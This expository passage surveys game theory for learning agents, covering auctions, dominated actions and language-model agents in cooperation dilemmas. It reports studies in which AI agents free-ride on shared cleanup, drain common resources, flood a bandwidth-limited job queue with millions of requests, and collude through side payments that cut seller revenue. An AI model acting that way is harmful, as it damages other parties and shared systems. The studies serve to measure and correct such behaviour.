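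A developer is unlikely to write such an algorithm by accident. Piliouras and colleagues designed it to show how little the no-regret property guarantees, and many common algorithms behave better. For example, *regret matching* chooses each action with a probability proportional to the agent's regret for not having always played it. Gibson proves that if all agents use regret matching, with a suitable rule for rounds when no action has positive regret, they eventually stop playing every action that iterated elimination removes. The regret for a dominated action falls further behind the highest regret by at least a fixed amount each round. Because the highest regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the dominated action's regret eventually becomes negative, and the algorithm stops choosing it. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves a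 similar result for a broad class of learners that includes multiplicative weights.

The scheduling trick also cannot keep no-regret learners away from a strictly dominant action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that followed a schedule of mutual cooperation would each have a regret of 0.4 per round on the rescaled payoffs, so they would not be no-regret learners. A buyer who knows only that some AI agents are no-regret learners can therefore count on them to find a strictly dominant action if the game has one, but not to avoid dominated actions in other games.

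### Why iterated elimination can take so long

Even learners that eventually complete iterated elimination may need an impractical number of rounds. Wu and colleagues demonstrate this with a game they call "diamond in the rough." Two agents, A and B, each choose a number from 1 to *K* and earn that number unless they get too far ahead. A pays a penalty if its number exceeds B's by more than 1, and B pays the penalty if its number exceeds A's at all. With three numbers and a penalty of 10, the payoffs are these, A's first:

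| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 | B chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 1** | 1, 1 | 1, −10 | 1, −10 |
| **A chooses 2** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −10 |
| **A chooses 3** | −10, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

At the start, the only dominated action is A's action 1, which always earns less than action 2. Once A drops it, B's 2 dominates B's 1. Then A's 3 dominates A's 2, and finally B's 3 dominates B's 2. Both agents end up playing 3, the best outcome for each.

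With *K* numbers, this takes 2*K* − 2 steps. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) notes that elimination always leaves each agent at least one action, so no game with two agents and *K* actions each can take more steps.

Old data slows the learners down. Multiplicative weights and similar algorithms add up payoffs over the whole history, so an action that used to be bad has to make up for its past losses before the agent will choose it. A simplified example shows how the delays build up. Suppose A plays 1 for the first 100 rounds and then switches to 2, and that each agent otherwise plays whichever of its actions has the highest total payoff.

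- During the first 100 rounds, B would have lost 10 per round by choosing 2, and it earned 1 per round by choosing 1. Its 2 is therefore 1,100 points behind. Once A has moved to 2, B's 2 gains only 1 point per round on B's 1, so B needs another 1,100 rounds to switch.
- By then, 1,200 rounds have passed with B at 1. In each of them, A's 3 fell 12 points further behind A's 2. A needs 14,400 more rounds to make up the difference.
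- A has now spent 15,500 rounds at 2, and B's 3 fell 12 points behind B's 2 in each of them. B needs another 186,000 rounds.

A game with only three actions per agent has taken about 200,000 rounds, and each delay is more than ten times as long as the one before. Wu and colleagues prove that this growth affects a large family of algorithms, including multiplicative weights, if the learning rate never rises and the penalty is large enough. With probability at least one quarter, one of the agents will not have started to play its best action after 3^(*K* − 2) rounds, where *K* is the number of actions. For 20 actions, that is about 387 million rounds.

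Minimizing swap regret doesn't solve the problem. The earlier limit on dominated actions applies directly only to the first step, since later steps depend on how thoroughly the other agent has dropped its bad actions. In the example, if A still plays 1 in a tenth of the rounds and 2 in the rest, playing 2 earns B an average of 0.8, while playing 1 earns it 1. B does better by playing 2 only once A plays 1 in fewer than a twelfth of the rounds. With ten actions and a penalty of 10, Wu and colleagues calculate that a state-of-the-art algorithm could bring average swap regret down to a billionth after 10 trillion rounds. Even then, the agents could fail to ever reach the best outcome and earn at most half of its total payoff.

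In one set of experiments, agents received only noisy payoffs for their own actions. When each agent had 20 actions, five existing algorithms completed just 5 or 6 of the 38 elimination steps in 100 million rounds.

### An algorithm that forgets

Wu and colleagues' solution is *Exp3 with Diminishing History*, or Exp3-DH, an algorithm that gradually reduces the weight of old payoffs. It uses the estimates for bandit feedback described above, but shrinks the old scores slightly before adding each new payoff. In round *t*, a payoff from an earlier round *s* has a weight of (*s*/*t*)^β, so a larger β makes older payoffs lose weight faster. If β is 10, a payoff from halfway through the history has about a thousandth of the weight of a current one.

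This prevents the delays from multiplying. In the main part of Wu and colleagues' upper limit, each elimination step increases the total time by a factor of (1 + 8/*D*)^(1/(1 + β)), where *D* is now the smallest gap at any step. If *D* is 0.2, this factor is 41 without forgetting and about 1.1 with β at 38. The number of rounds then grows only polynomially with the size of the game, roughly as a fixed power of it. However, the proof assumes that all the agents use Exp3-DH, which an agent can't count on when it doesn't know the others.

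Faster elimination is not always desirable, as the used-car market shows. Wu and colleagues simulated a market with one buyer and either 50 or 200 sellers, whose cars all differed in quality. The buyer chose a price while each seller decided whether to pay a small cost to list a car. Elimination drives out the best cars first, as in the simpler market with three types of car, and here it continues until nobody lists one. With 50 sellers, this takes at least 99 steps.

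Standard learners were slow to reach the collapse. For instance, sellers who did well when prices were high still have those profits in their totals after prices fall, so they keep listing cars. Agents that used Exp3-DH reached the collapse much sooner. Faster learning brings both agents to their best outcome in the diamond-in-the-rough game, but in the car market it ends trades sooner that would have benefited both sides, since the buyer valued each car at 1.5 times its quality.

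### Playing a dominated action to gain information

An agent may also have a good reason to play a dominated action. Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022), in *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models*, consider agents that meet a new stranger in every round and want to know how strangers usually behave. An agent can stay out, or it can enter in one of two ways. If it enters, the stranger responds with *L* or *R* without seeing which way the agent chose. The agent's payoffs are these:

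| | Stranger plays *L* | Stranger plays *R* |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 0 | 0 |
| **Small entry** | −1 | −1 |
| **Full entry** | 2 | −5 |

Small entry is strictly dominated by staying out. But an agent that stays out learns nothing about strangers, while both kinds of entry reveal the same information. Full entry is worthwhile only if strangers play *L* more than five sevenths of the time. If the agent thinks *L* and *R* are equally likely, it expects to lose 1.5 by testing how strangers play with full entry, but only 1 with small entry. A patient agent may accept the smaller loss, because it could earn up to 2 in every later round if most strangers turn out to play *L*.

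These experiments can change what the strangers learn. A stranger does best by answering small entry with *R* and full entry with *L*. If most of the agents that enter are testing with small entry, strangers learn to play *R*, which makes full entry unprofitable. Clark and colleagues prove that a population of patient, long-lived agents can settle into a state where almost everyone stays out and gets 0, even though full entry answered by *L* would give the agent 2 and the stranger 1.

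If an agent knows it has a strictly dominant action, it has no reason to run such tests in a game like this, because nothing it learned about strangers would change its choice. An agent that doesn't yet know its own payoffs still has to try its other actions, and the limit of regret divided by *D* also applies to those trials.

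## Why do learning bidders fail to settle on the truthful bid?

A learner rarely strays from a strictly dominant action because each mistake lowers its payoff by at least a fixed amount. When actions tie, a mistake may not lower its payoff at all. Ties are common in the *second-price auction*, the standard example of an environment designed so that participants need not model each other. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins the item but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder's *value* is what the item is worth to it, and a *truthful* bid, which equals that value, is only weakly dominant because other bids often earn the same payoff.

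Let *v* be the bidder's value and *m* the highest rival bid. The bidder earns *v* − *m* if it wins and 0 if it loses. Its own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays.

- If *m* is below *v*, winning is profitable, and the truthful bid wins. A bid below *m* would lose and earn 0.
- If *m* is above *v*, winning would cost more than the item is worth, and the truthful bid loses. A bid above *m* would win at a loss.
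- If *m* equals *v*, the bidder earns 0 whether it wins or not.

The truthful bid therefore never earns less than another bid, and it earns more than each other bid in at least one case. But in many cases the two earn the same. The table shows what a bidder with a value of 0.5 earns from three bids.

| | Highest rival bid 0.2 | Highest rival bid 0.4 | Highest rival bid 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bids 0.1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
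| **Bids 0.3** | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bids 0.5** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the rival always bids 0.8, experience gives this bidder no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.1.

The ties also give the auction many Nash equilibria. Suppose one bidder has a value of 1 and the other a value of 0.5. If both are truthful, the first wins and pays 0.5. Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* that any two bids between 0.5 and 1 form an equilibrium if the first bidder bids higher. Bids of 0.8 and 0.1 are also an equilibrium, with a price of only 0.1, because the second bidder would have to pay 0.8 to win.

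### Two learning bidders

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied which of these outcomes learning agents reach. In their model, two owners each tell their own software agent what an item is worth to them. The agents then use the multiplicative weights algorithm to bid against each other in a long series of auctions for identical items. After each auction, an agent can see what every possible bid would have earned. Bids come in small steps, and no agent may bid above the value its owner reported.

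When the two agents had values of 1 and 0.5, the one with the higher value soon won every auction, but it paid only about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5. Its bids were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The other agent kept bidding across the whole range from 0 to 0.5, somewhat more often at the higher end.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that two multiplicative-weights agents with different values always end up in this kind of pattern. The process has three stages:

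1. At first, both agents bid at random. The low-value agent sometimes wins, and its higher bids win more often, so they gain weight. The truthful bid of 0.5 always does at least as well as the others, so its probability never falls. If bids come in steps of 0.01, the agent has 51 possible bids and makes the truthful one at least 2% of the time.
2. Those truthful bids teach the high-value agent to bid above 0.5. Whenever its rival bids 0.5, a bid of 0.51 wins and earns 0.5, while any bid below 0.5 earns nothing. The probability of a low bid shrinks by a roughly constant factor over each stretch of rounds, so the agent makes only a limited number of them.
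3. Once the high-value agent always bids above 0.5, every bid its rival could make earns 0. Multiplicative weights changes the balance between two bids only when they earn different amounts, so the low-value agent's probabilities stop moving.

The low-value agent keeps bidding the way it learned to in the first stage. Its bids would average 0.25 if it had learned nothing, and its few early wins raised that average to about 0.27.

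Neither agent does badly by its own measure. The low-value agent would lose whatever it bid, so it has no regret, and the high-value agent wins at a low price. The item also goes to the bidder who values it most, but the seller receives little more than half of what truthful bids would have brought in. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the seller's loss to be smaller in real advertising auctions, which have many bidders with varying values, but they say it is far from clear that it would be small.

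Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, extend the result to any truthful auction that does not use randomness, as long as the winner makes a profit. They also find that the runner-up in a second-price auction does settle on the truthful bid if its learning rate is much higher than the winner's, because it turns that bid's small early lead into near certainty before the winner stops bidding low. But an agent may not know in advance whether it will be the runner-up.

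### Why owners gain by misreporting

An owner can exploit these low prices by lying to its own agent. Suppose an owner's true value is 0.4 and its rival's is 0.5. If both report truthfully, the first owner's agent ends up losing every auction and earns nothing. If the first owner reports a value of 1, its agent becomes the high bidder in the example above. It wins every auction at an average price of about 0.27, so the owner gains about 0.13 per auction on average.

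Kolumbus and Nisan simulated this case over 50,000 auctions. The owner profited once it reported a value far enough above 0.5, and it earned more when it exaggerated more. An agent given a very high value almost never bids below 0.5, so the rival agent wins fewer early auctions and learns less about the advantage of bidding high.

This is consistent with the proof that truthful bidding is dominant. The proof compares two bids against the same rival bid, so it assumes that the bidder's choice doesn't affect the rival's bid. That assumption holds for a single bid but not for the owner's report, which changes what the rival's agent learns to bid.

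Exaggerating is not dominant either. If the other owner reports 0.9 instead of 0.5, that owner's agent will bid at least 0.45 on average. An owner who values the item at 0.4 but reported 1 then loses at least 0.05 per auction. To choose a report, an owner has to predict the other owner's report, the kind of prediction the second-price auction was supposed to make unnecessary.

### First-price auctions

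In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays its own bid. No bid is dominant, because the best bid is just above the rival's, if that is profitable. Yet Kolumbus and Nisan found that truthful reporting is safer in this auction. When the bidders' values were 1 and 0.5, their agents settled on a price of about 0.5.

In this auction, by contrast, few bids earn the same payoff. When the low-value agent bids 0.5, the high-value agent overpays by 0.29 by bidding 0.8 instead of 0.51, so it learns to bid less. If the high-value agent drops to 0.4, the low-value agent can win with 0.41 and make a profit of 0.09, which pushes the bids back up. An owner with a value of 0.4 who reported a value of 1 would therefore win at about 0.5 and lose about 0.1 each time. Truthful reporting is dominant for owners in this auction, apart from a loss that vanishes over time.

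Kolumbus and Nisan's proof covers *mean-based* algorithms, which rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is far below another's. This class includes multiplicative weights. The proof also assumes that the agents' long-run pattern of bids converges, as it did in the simulations.

The result doesn't carry over to every auction in which winners pay their bids. Kolumbus and Nisan also simulated the sale of two advertising slots, one with twice as many clicks as the other. Two owners with equal values did best when one exaggerated as much as possible and the other reported about 54% of its true value. This left the seller with 11% of the total value, compared with 31% under truthful reports.

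### Would more exploration help?

Feng and colleagues had earlier reached a result more favorable to truthful bidding in second-price auctions. In their model, all the agents first bid at random for a long time and then switch to a mean-based algorithm. From then on, each agent bids truthfully with high probability in every round.

Random bidding helps because the low-value agent then faces some rival bids it can beat. Suppose its value is 0.5 and the rival's bids are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Bidding 0.5 earns 0.02 more per round than bidding 0.3, because the rival bids between 0.3 and 0.5 a fifth of the time, and winning those rounds yields an average profit of 0.1. After 100,000 rounds, 0.5 is about 2,000 points ahead. With a learning rate of 0.01, its weight is more than 400 million times that of 0.3. But 0.5 leads 0.49 by only about 5 points, so its weight is just 5% higher than that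 of 0.49.

Exploration can lose money, since agents that bid at random sometimes pay more than the item is worth to them. Besides exploration, the two studies differ in how they set bidders' values. Feng and colleagues draw new values for every bidder in each round, while Kolumbus and Nisan keep them fixed. With new values, the low bidder in one round may be the high bidder in the next, so each agent continues to meet rivals that it can profitably beat. Aggarwal and colleagues consider this the main factor, because agents learn to bid truthfully if their ranking keeps changing but may not if it is stable.

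### Making the truthful bid strictly dominant

If the ranking is stable, the seller can add the missing variation by randomizing the auction itself. Aggarwal and colleagues' *staircase auction* is a simple example. The seller picks one of two bidders with a coin flip and gives it the item with a probability equal to its bid, which must be between 0 and 1. If any bid in that range is allowed, the winner should pay half its bid. A bidder with value *v* that bids *b* then has an expected payoff of

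½ × *b* × (*v* − *b*/2).

The truthful bid is now strictly dominant because a bidder with value *v* earns (*v* − *b*)²/4 less by making any other bid *b*, whatever its rival does. For example, a bidder with a value of 0.5 loses 0.01 per round by bidding 0.3.

Running the staircase auction on its own reduces both efficiency and revenue. When two bidders with values of 1 and 0.5 bid truthfully, the item goes to the high-value bidder only half the time, goes to the other bidder a quarter of the time, and otherwise remains unsold. The seller's average revenue is about 0.31, compared with 0.5 from a second-price auction with truthful bids.

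Mixing the two works better, because even a small share of staircase rounds breaks the ties. If the seller uses the staircase auction in a random 10% of rounds, its revenue rises to about 0.48 once the agents have learned to bid truthfully. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that mean-based agents eventually learn to bid truthfully in any auction where the truthful bid is strictly best. Owners then have almost nothing to gain by misreporting, because each agent learns to bid its reported value regardless of what the others report.

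With more staircase rounds, the agents learn faster but the seller earns less. If the seller keeps the same mixture of auctions throughout, its total revenue shortfall compared with truthful second-price bidding grows roughly as *T*^(3/4), where *T* is the number of rounds. The seller can reduce this to roughly √*T* by starting with only staircase auctions and switching once to second-price auctions. For a million rounds, these are about 32,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The ties return after the switch, but by then the agents favor truthful bids, and ties do not change their weights. The seller must fix the switch date in advance so that bidders cannot influence it.

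### Changing the payoffs directly

A designer who controls the payoffs can make an action strictly dominant in other games too. In *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2025) call weak dominance a "crucial security flaw" in many classical mechanisms, because agents that are not perfectly rational may deviate when doing so barely lowers their payoff, or doesn't lower it at all. They design rewards so that the intended action earns strictly more than any alternative. If every reward must lie between −*B* and *B*, this gap can be at most 2*B*. A wider gap also lowers the upper bound on the number of mistakes a no-regret learner can make.

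Two levels of reward are enough to make any chosen action strictly dominant, as Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Game Changer Problem*, prove. The designer pays the higher amount when an agent takes that action and the lower amount when it doesn't, whatever the others do. On the road without traffic rules, an authority could make keeping left dominant with these payoffs:

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
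|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps left** | 1 | 1 (was 0) |
| **Agent keeps right** | 0 | 0 (was 1) |

Han and colleagues measure the cost of a redesign by adding up all the changes to the payoffs, which gives 2 for each driver and 4 in total. McMahan and colleagues also consider a measure that counts payoff changes only for outcomes that actually occur. By that measure, the redesign costs nothing if both drivers keep left, since each still receives 1. But the authority must be able to compensate a driver who keeps left and meets one who doesn't, and it may have to do so while the drivers are still learning.

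An attacker who can alter the payoffs could use the same method to make a harmful action dominant. Han and colleagues warn that such an attack may be hard to detect if it uses only reward values that normally occur in the game. They recommend checking for small changes, which makes attacks harder to carry out.

### Payments between agents

Bidders can also change each other's payoffs. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) let owners instruct their agents to pay other agents after each round, depending on what everyone bid. In a second-price auction with values of 1 and 0.5, the high-value agent can pay its rival 0.01 whenever the rival bids 0. The rival would lose the auction anyway, so bidding 0 is now strictly better for it than any other losing bid. The high-value agent then wins, pays the seller nothing, and keeps 0.99 per round.

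Under the arrangement, the high-value agent also commits to pay its rivals a very large sum if it ever bids anything except its true value. This makes the truthful bid strictly dominant for that agent, and paying the agent to bid less becomes too expensive for its rivals. Once the agents have learned, the high-value agent almost never has to pay the large sum. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that no owner can then gain more than a tiny amount by changing its payment instructions. The result holds for any no-regret learners and any number of bidders, provided the two highest values differ.

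First-price auctions are also vulnerable. With the same two values, the high-value owner does best to offer 0.25 whenever the rival bids 0. In Kolumbus and colleagues' equilibrium, the high-value owner's average payoff rises from about 0.5 to 0.56, and the other owner's rises from about 0 to 0.25. Under their bid formulas, the seller's revenue falls from about 0.5 to 0.10.

Adding some staircase rounds would not prevent such payments. In the 10% mixture, a bidder with a value of 0.5 loses only about 0.006 per round by bidding 0, so a payment of 0.01 would still more than cover the loss. The high-value bidder would save 0.45 per round. Truthful bidding is strictly dominant under the auction's rules, but not when agents can also pay each other outside the auction.

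## Is the dominant action safe for everyone else?

When one bidder pays another to bid less, both can gain while the seller loses. The test for dominance leaves out such losses because it compares only the agent's own payoffs. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma would still be strictly dominant if it took an extra 1,000 points from the other agent or gave that agent 1,000 points.

### A public goods game

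In a *public goods game*, each agent decides how much of its own money to put into a shared project that pays everyone equally. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven language-model agents 20 tokens each per round, multiplied their total contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. Each agent's payoff was

(*e* − *c*) + *m* × *C* / *N*,

where *e* is the number of tokens it starts with, *c* is its own contribution, *C* is the total contribution of all *N* agents, and *m* is the multiplier. For each token it contributes, an agent gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23. It therefore loses about 0.77 per token whatever the others do, which makes contributing nothing strictly dominant.

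| | No others contribute | Three others contribute all 20 | All six others contribute all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent contributes 20** | 4.57 | 18.29 | 32.00 |
| **Agent contributes 0** | 20.00 | 33.71 | 47.43 |

The agent gains 15.43 by keeping its 20 tokens, while the other six lose a total of 27.43. If all seven keep their tokens, each ends up with 20 instead of 32.

The loss can be much greater in larger groups. With 100 agents and a multiplier of 50, each token returns only 0.5 to its contributor, so contributing nothing is strictly dominant. If all agents do this, each ends the round with 20 tokens instead of the 1,000 they would each have if everyone contributed everything.

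When the multiplier is between 1 and the number of agents, contributing nothing is the dominant action but the worst one for the group, because the group gains from every contribution. When the multiplier exceeds the number of agents, contributing everything is both strictly dominant and best for the group. For example, with seven agents and a multiplier of 8, each token returns about 1.14 to its contributor.

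Learning agents will find the dominant action in either case. If the agents in the table choose only between 0 and 20 tokens, the difference in payoff between the two choices is 36% of the range of payoffs. The earlier limit on a no-regret learner's mistakes then implies that an agent using multiplicative weights would contribute in at most about 164 of 10,000 rounds on average.

### Language models in high-stakes dilemmas

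Language models don't always take the dominant action, even when they can identify it. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. The scenarios are based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog with 1,612 usable entries. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 risks that involve a strategic choice between several parties and matched each to one or more of six simple two-player games. It then wrote a story for each of the 1,816 matches, with payoffs from −10 to 10, and graded the stories for realism and fit with the intended game. The benchmark keeps stories that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both.

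One model both wrote and graded the stories, so independent checks matter. In an automatic check, 99.7% of the scenarios had payoffs in the right order for their game. Two people also read 30 of the stories without seeing the payoffs, and they assigned the same game to 26 of them.

In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, a defense minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival country faces the same choice. Speeding up counts as defecting. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

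The benchmark also includes a game called No Conflict, in which the dominant action is best for everyone. The table compares how often models chose the action that maximizes the players' combined payoff. Each model played against itself.

| | Scenarios | Average of 15 models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No Conflict** | 28 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 490 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

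The dominant action is best for the group in No Conflict but harmful in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model that always chose it would score 1 in the first game and 0 in the second. Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest score in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest.

Models' choices depend heavily on how the prompt presents the game. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, models defected, the equilibrium action, 91% of the time on average. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories also lowered the share of welfare-maximizing choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken, another game of conflict, by 10.6 percentage points. Models that cooperate in the story version seem to respond to more than the payoffs in the matrix.

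*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) removed that ambiguity by telling models to maximize their own points. It tested five models, one both with and without step-by-step reasoning, in four dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In single-round games, the recent models almost always defected, usually 100% of the time. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half of the time, but it contributed nothing in about 80% of its public goods decisions.

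### Does better reasoning lead to free-riding?

In 2025, researchers suspected that training models to reason made them less cooperative. In the seven-agent game above, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed an average of 5.4 of its 20 tokens, and 5 or fewer in 69% of its decisions. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no such training, averaged 18.7 and never contributed 5 or fewer. The prompts did not give the models a goal, so these differences reflect each model's default behavior.

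*CoopEval* complicates this explanation, since recent models without reasoning defected too. Other results suggest that the stated goal matters a great deal. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), groups of six agents could contribute to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of its target, a catastrophe might destroy everyone's savings. When the chance of a catastrophe was zero, contributing was strictly dominated, yet four of the five models still contributed. Most models contributed less in this condition when told that only their own final cash payoff mattered.

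Cooperation of this kind may be a habit, since several of the models correctly worked out which choice paid better at each level of risk but barely changed what they contributed. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) also shows models departing from the usual human pattern, in which contributions to a public good decline over time. Of eleven models in a repeated public goods game, seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same amount and one contributed less.

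Late-2026 models have been less cooperative in a more demanding task. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed teams of five agents beside a polluted river. Agents earn rewards only by collecting apples, which grow only if someone cleans the river. They first have to discover which tools remove which kinds of waste. Each team plays five trials under the same hidden rules, and agents can keep notes from one trial to the next.

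For nearly every model, fewer agents shared the cleaning as the trials went on, though they weren't instructed to free-ride. Teams of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna cleaned less in later trials and earned less as a result, while Claude Opus 5.5 kept both its cleaning and its earnings high. One agent wrote a typical argument for stopping in its notes: "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Guo and colleagues tested each model on only three configurations of the task, so small differences between models may be due to chance, but the decline was common to almost all of them.

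### Changing the incentives

If models defect because defecting gives them a higher payoff, changing the payoffs should help more than asking them to cooperate. Cobben and colleagues tested five interventions on six models by adding text to the scenarios. The added text let players exchange messages, sign binding contracts, agree on penalties, pay each other, or receive private recommendations from a trusted mediator. Without an intervention, the models chose the welfare-maximizing action 62% of the time. The mediator raised this to 93%, the largest improvement, while contracts raised it only to 65%.

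The mediator's success is surprising in game theory because a recommendation doesn't change the payoffs. An agent told to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma still earns more by defecting. But the models scored 93%, which means they failed in only about 107 of 1,535 scenarios. Even if all those failures were in Prisoner's Dilemmas, the models cooperated in at least three quarters of the 490 they played. They probably followed the recommendation because it came from a trusted source, which wouldn't sway an agent that cares only about its own payoff.

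Interventions can also backfire when no action is dominant. In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each does best by going straight if the other swerves and swerving if the other goes straight. When models read in the added text that the other driver would swerve, they often went straight. Crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages.

Tewolde and colleagues used a more powerful kind of mediator, which acts for the agents that delegate their decision to it. Its plan is public. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it could cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. With the usual numbers, the agent's payoffs are then:

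| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Agent cooperates** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is now weakly dominant. It earns the same as defecting if the other agent does not delegate, and 2 more if the other agent does. If both agents delegate, each earns 3 instead of the 1 they would earn if both defected. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, though, because an agent gains nothing by being the only one to delegate.

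A contract can go further by making cooperation strictly dominant. Suppose both agents agree that a lone defector will pay the cooperator 3:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 3 (was 0) |
| **Agent defects** | 2 (was 5) | 1 |

Any payment above 2 has this effect. The contract adds no outside money, since one agent receives exactly what the other pays. Bidders can use the same tool against a seller, but here it prevents harm to the players themselves.

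Each agent in *CoopEval* had to design and propose a mediator or a contract, and a vote selected one. The contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant in 94% of cases in the public goods game and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Tewolde and colleagues also tested two mechanisms that rely on later rounds. In *repetition*, the same agents meet again, so a defector may face retaliation. In *reputation*, agents meet a new partner each round and can see how that partner treated others, so a defector may lose the cooperation of future partners. The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation each mechanism recovered, averaged over the four dilemmas. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

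| Mechanism | Mixed population | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' records | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, with partners' records only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without repetition, mediation or contracts, competition drives out the few models that cooperate, but when one of these mechanisms is in place, it drives out models that fail to cooperate when cooperation is in their interest. GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B, for instance, did not reliably delegate to a mediator even when they would have benefited.

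Reputation did worst because models made poor use of the records. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, so a good reputation brought little benefit.

The benefits can be unequal even when the total is high. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 14% more than the gain from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only 56% of it. This is possible because contract payments can leave one side with much more than the other.

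### The flooded job queue

Agents can also harm each other when nobody has formally defined the game they are playing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon began running background programs that sent requests 30 times per second to get their jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

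Anthropic did not establish that flooding was a dominant action, although this looks like a public goods problem with free bandwidth as the shared good. It published no payoffs for the agents and did not report how an agent would have done if it alone had sent fewer requests. If the queue was already jammed, extra requests may not have helped even the agent that sent them. Anthropic attributes the failure to conformity, since agents built on the same model tend to act alike in the same situation.

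To test for dominance, an experimenter could fix the other agents' request rates and vary one agent's rate, then repeat the test at several levels of congestion. Flooding would be strictly dominant only if it left that agent better off than every slower rate at every level, counting both the jobs it got and the drawbacks of sending more requests.

Agents may overuse a shared resource even when overuse is not their dominant action. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), agents based on language models drew too much from a shared energy reserve, although non-cooperative play, with each agent pursuing its own interests, would have sustained it at the benchmark's standard setting. Better planning may be enough to fix this kind of mistake, but it makes overuse more certain when overuse is dominant.

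### Should an agent leave the repair to institutions?

Someone who deploys an agent could reply that the agent works for its principal, so it should take the dominant action, and that laws, platform rules and contracts should deal with the harm to others.

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, offers some support for the dominant action. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that such people have a duty of loyalty to act for their principal's benefit. It argues that designers should build loyalty into AI agents too. In the seven-agent public goods game, an agent that contributes its 20 tokens costs its principal 15.43 to give strangers 27.43. A principal who never agreed to this could reasonably object. But the duty of loyalty has limits, because a principal can't authorize an agent to break the law.

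One agent's restraint may also achieve nothing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that other organizations' agents will quickly take whatever a restrained agent leaves of a shared resource, and concludes that limits have to be part of the shared rules.

Guo and colleagues observed this in a second task, where apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. With one agent from each of five models in the same orchard, Claude Opus 5.5 soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, because the others ate them. The orchard ran out as quickly as it did for teams of the other models. In the river task, however, Claude kept cleaning although two of the other models almost stopped, and the mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one. Claude's own return fell far below what it earned in the all-Claude team,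 so a lone cooperator can help the group a lot while leaving its own principal worse off.

The case for leaving harm to institutions is weaker when one principal has several agents. If a company runs *k* of the seven agents in the public goods game, each token that one of them contributes returns *k* × 0.23 tokens to the company. If *k* is five or more, the company gets back more than one token, so it gains from every contribution its agents make, whatever the others do. An agent that maximizes only its own payoff would still contribute nothing, which is against the company's interests. Reid and colleagues give the example of an organization whose agents share a daily allowance of paid requests to an online service. Each agent uses as many as it likes, the allowance runs out early, and every agent's task stalls.

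Institutions may also be missing where an agent most needs a default. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organization controls, systems in which several organizations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority, such as the public internet. An agent is most likely to meet strangers in open environments. Anthropic points out that agents there have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to.

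Even where an institution exists, someone has to pay to enforce its rules. In the experiment of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents could join a group whose members had 20 extra tokens for rewards and punishments. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. In a group of seven, if the other six members each spent one token to punish a free-rider, the total penalty of 18 would wipe out the free-rider's gain of 15.43. If only five did, the penalty would be 15 and the free-rider would still profit.

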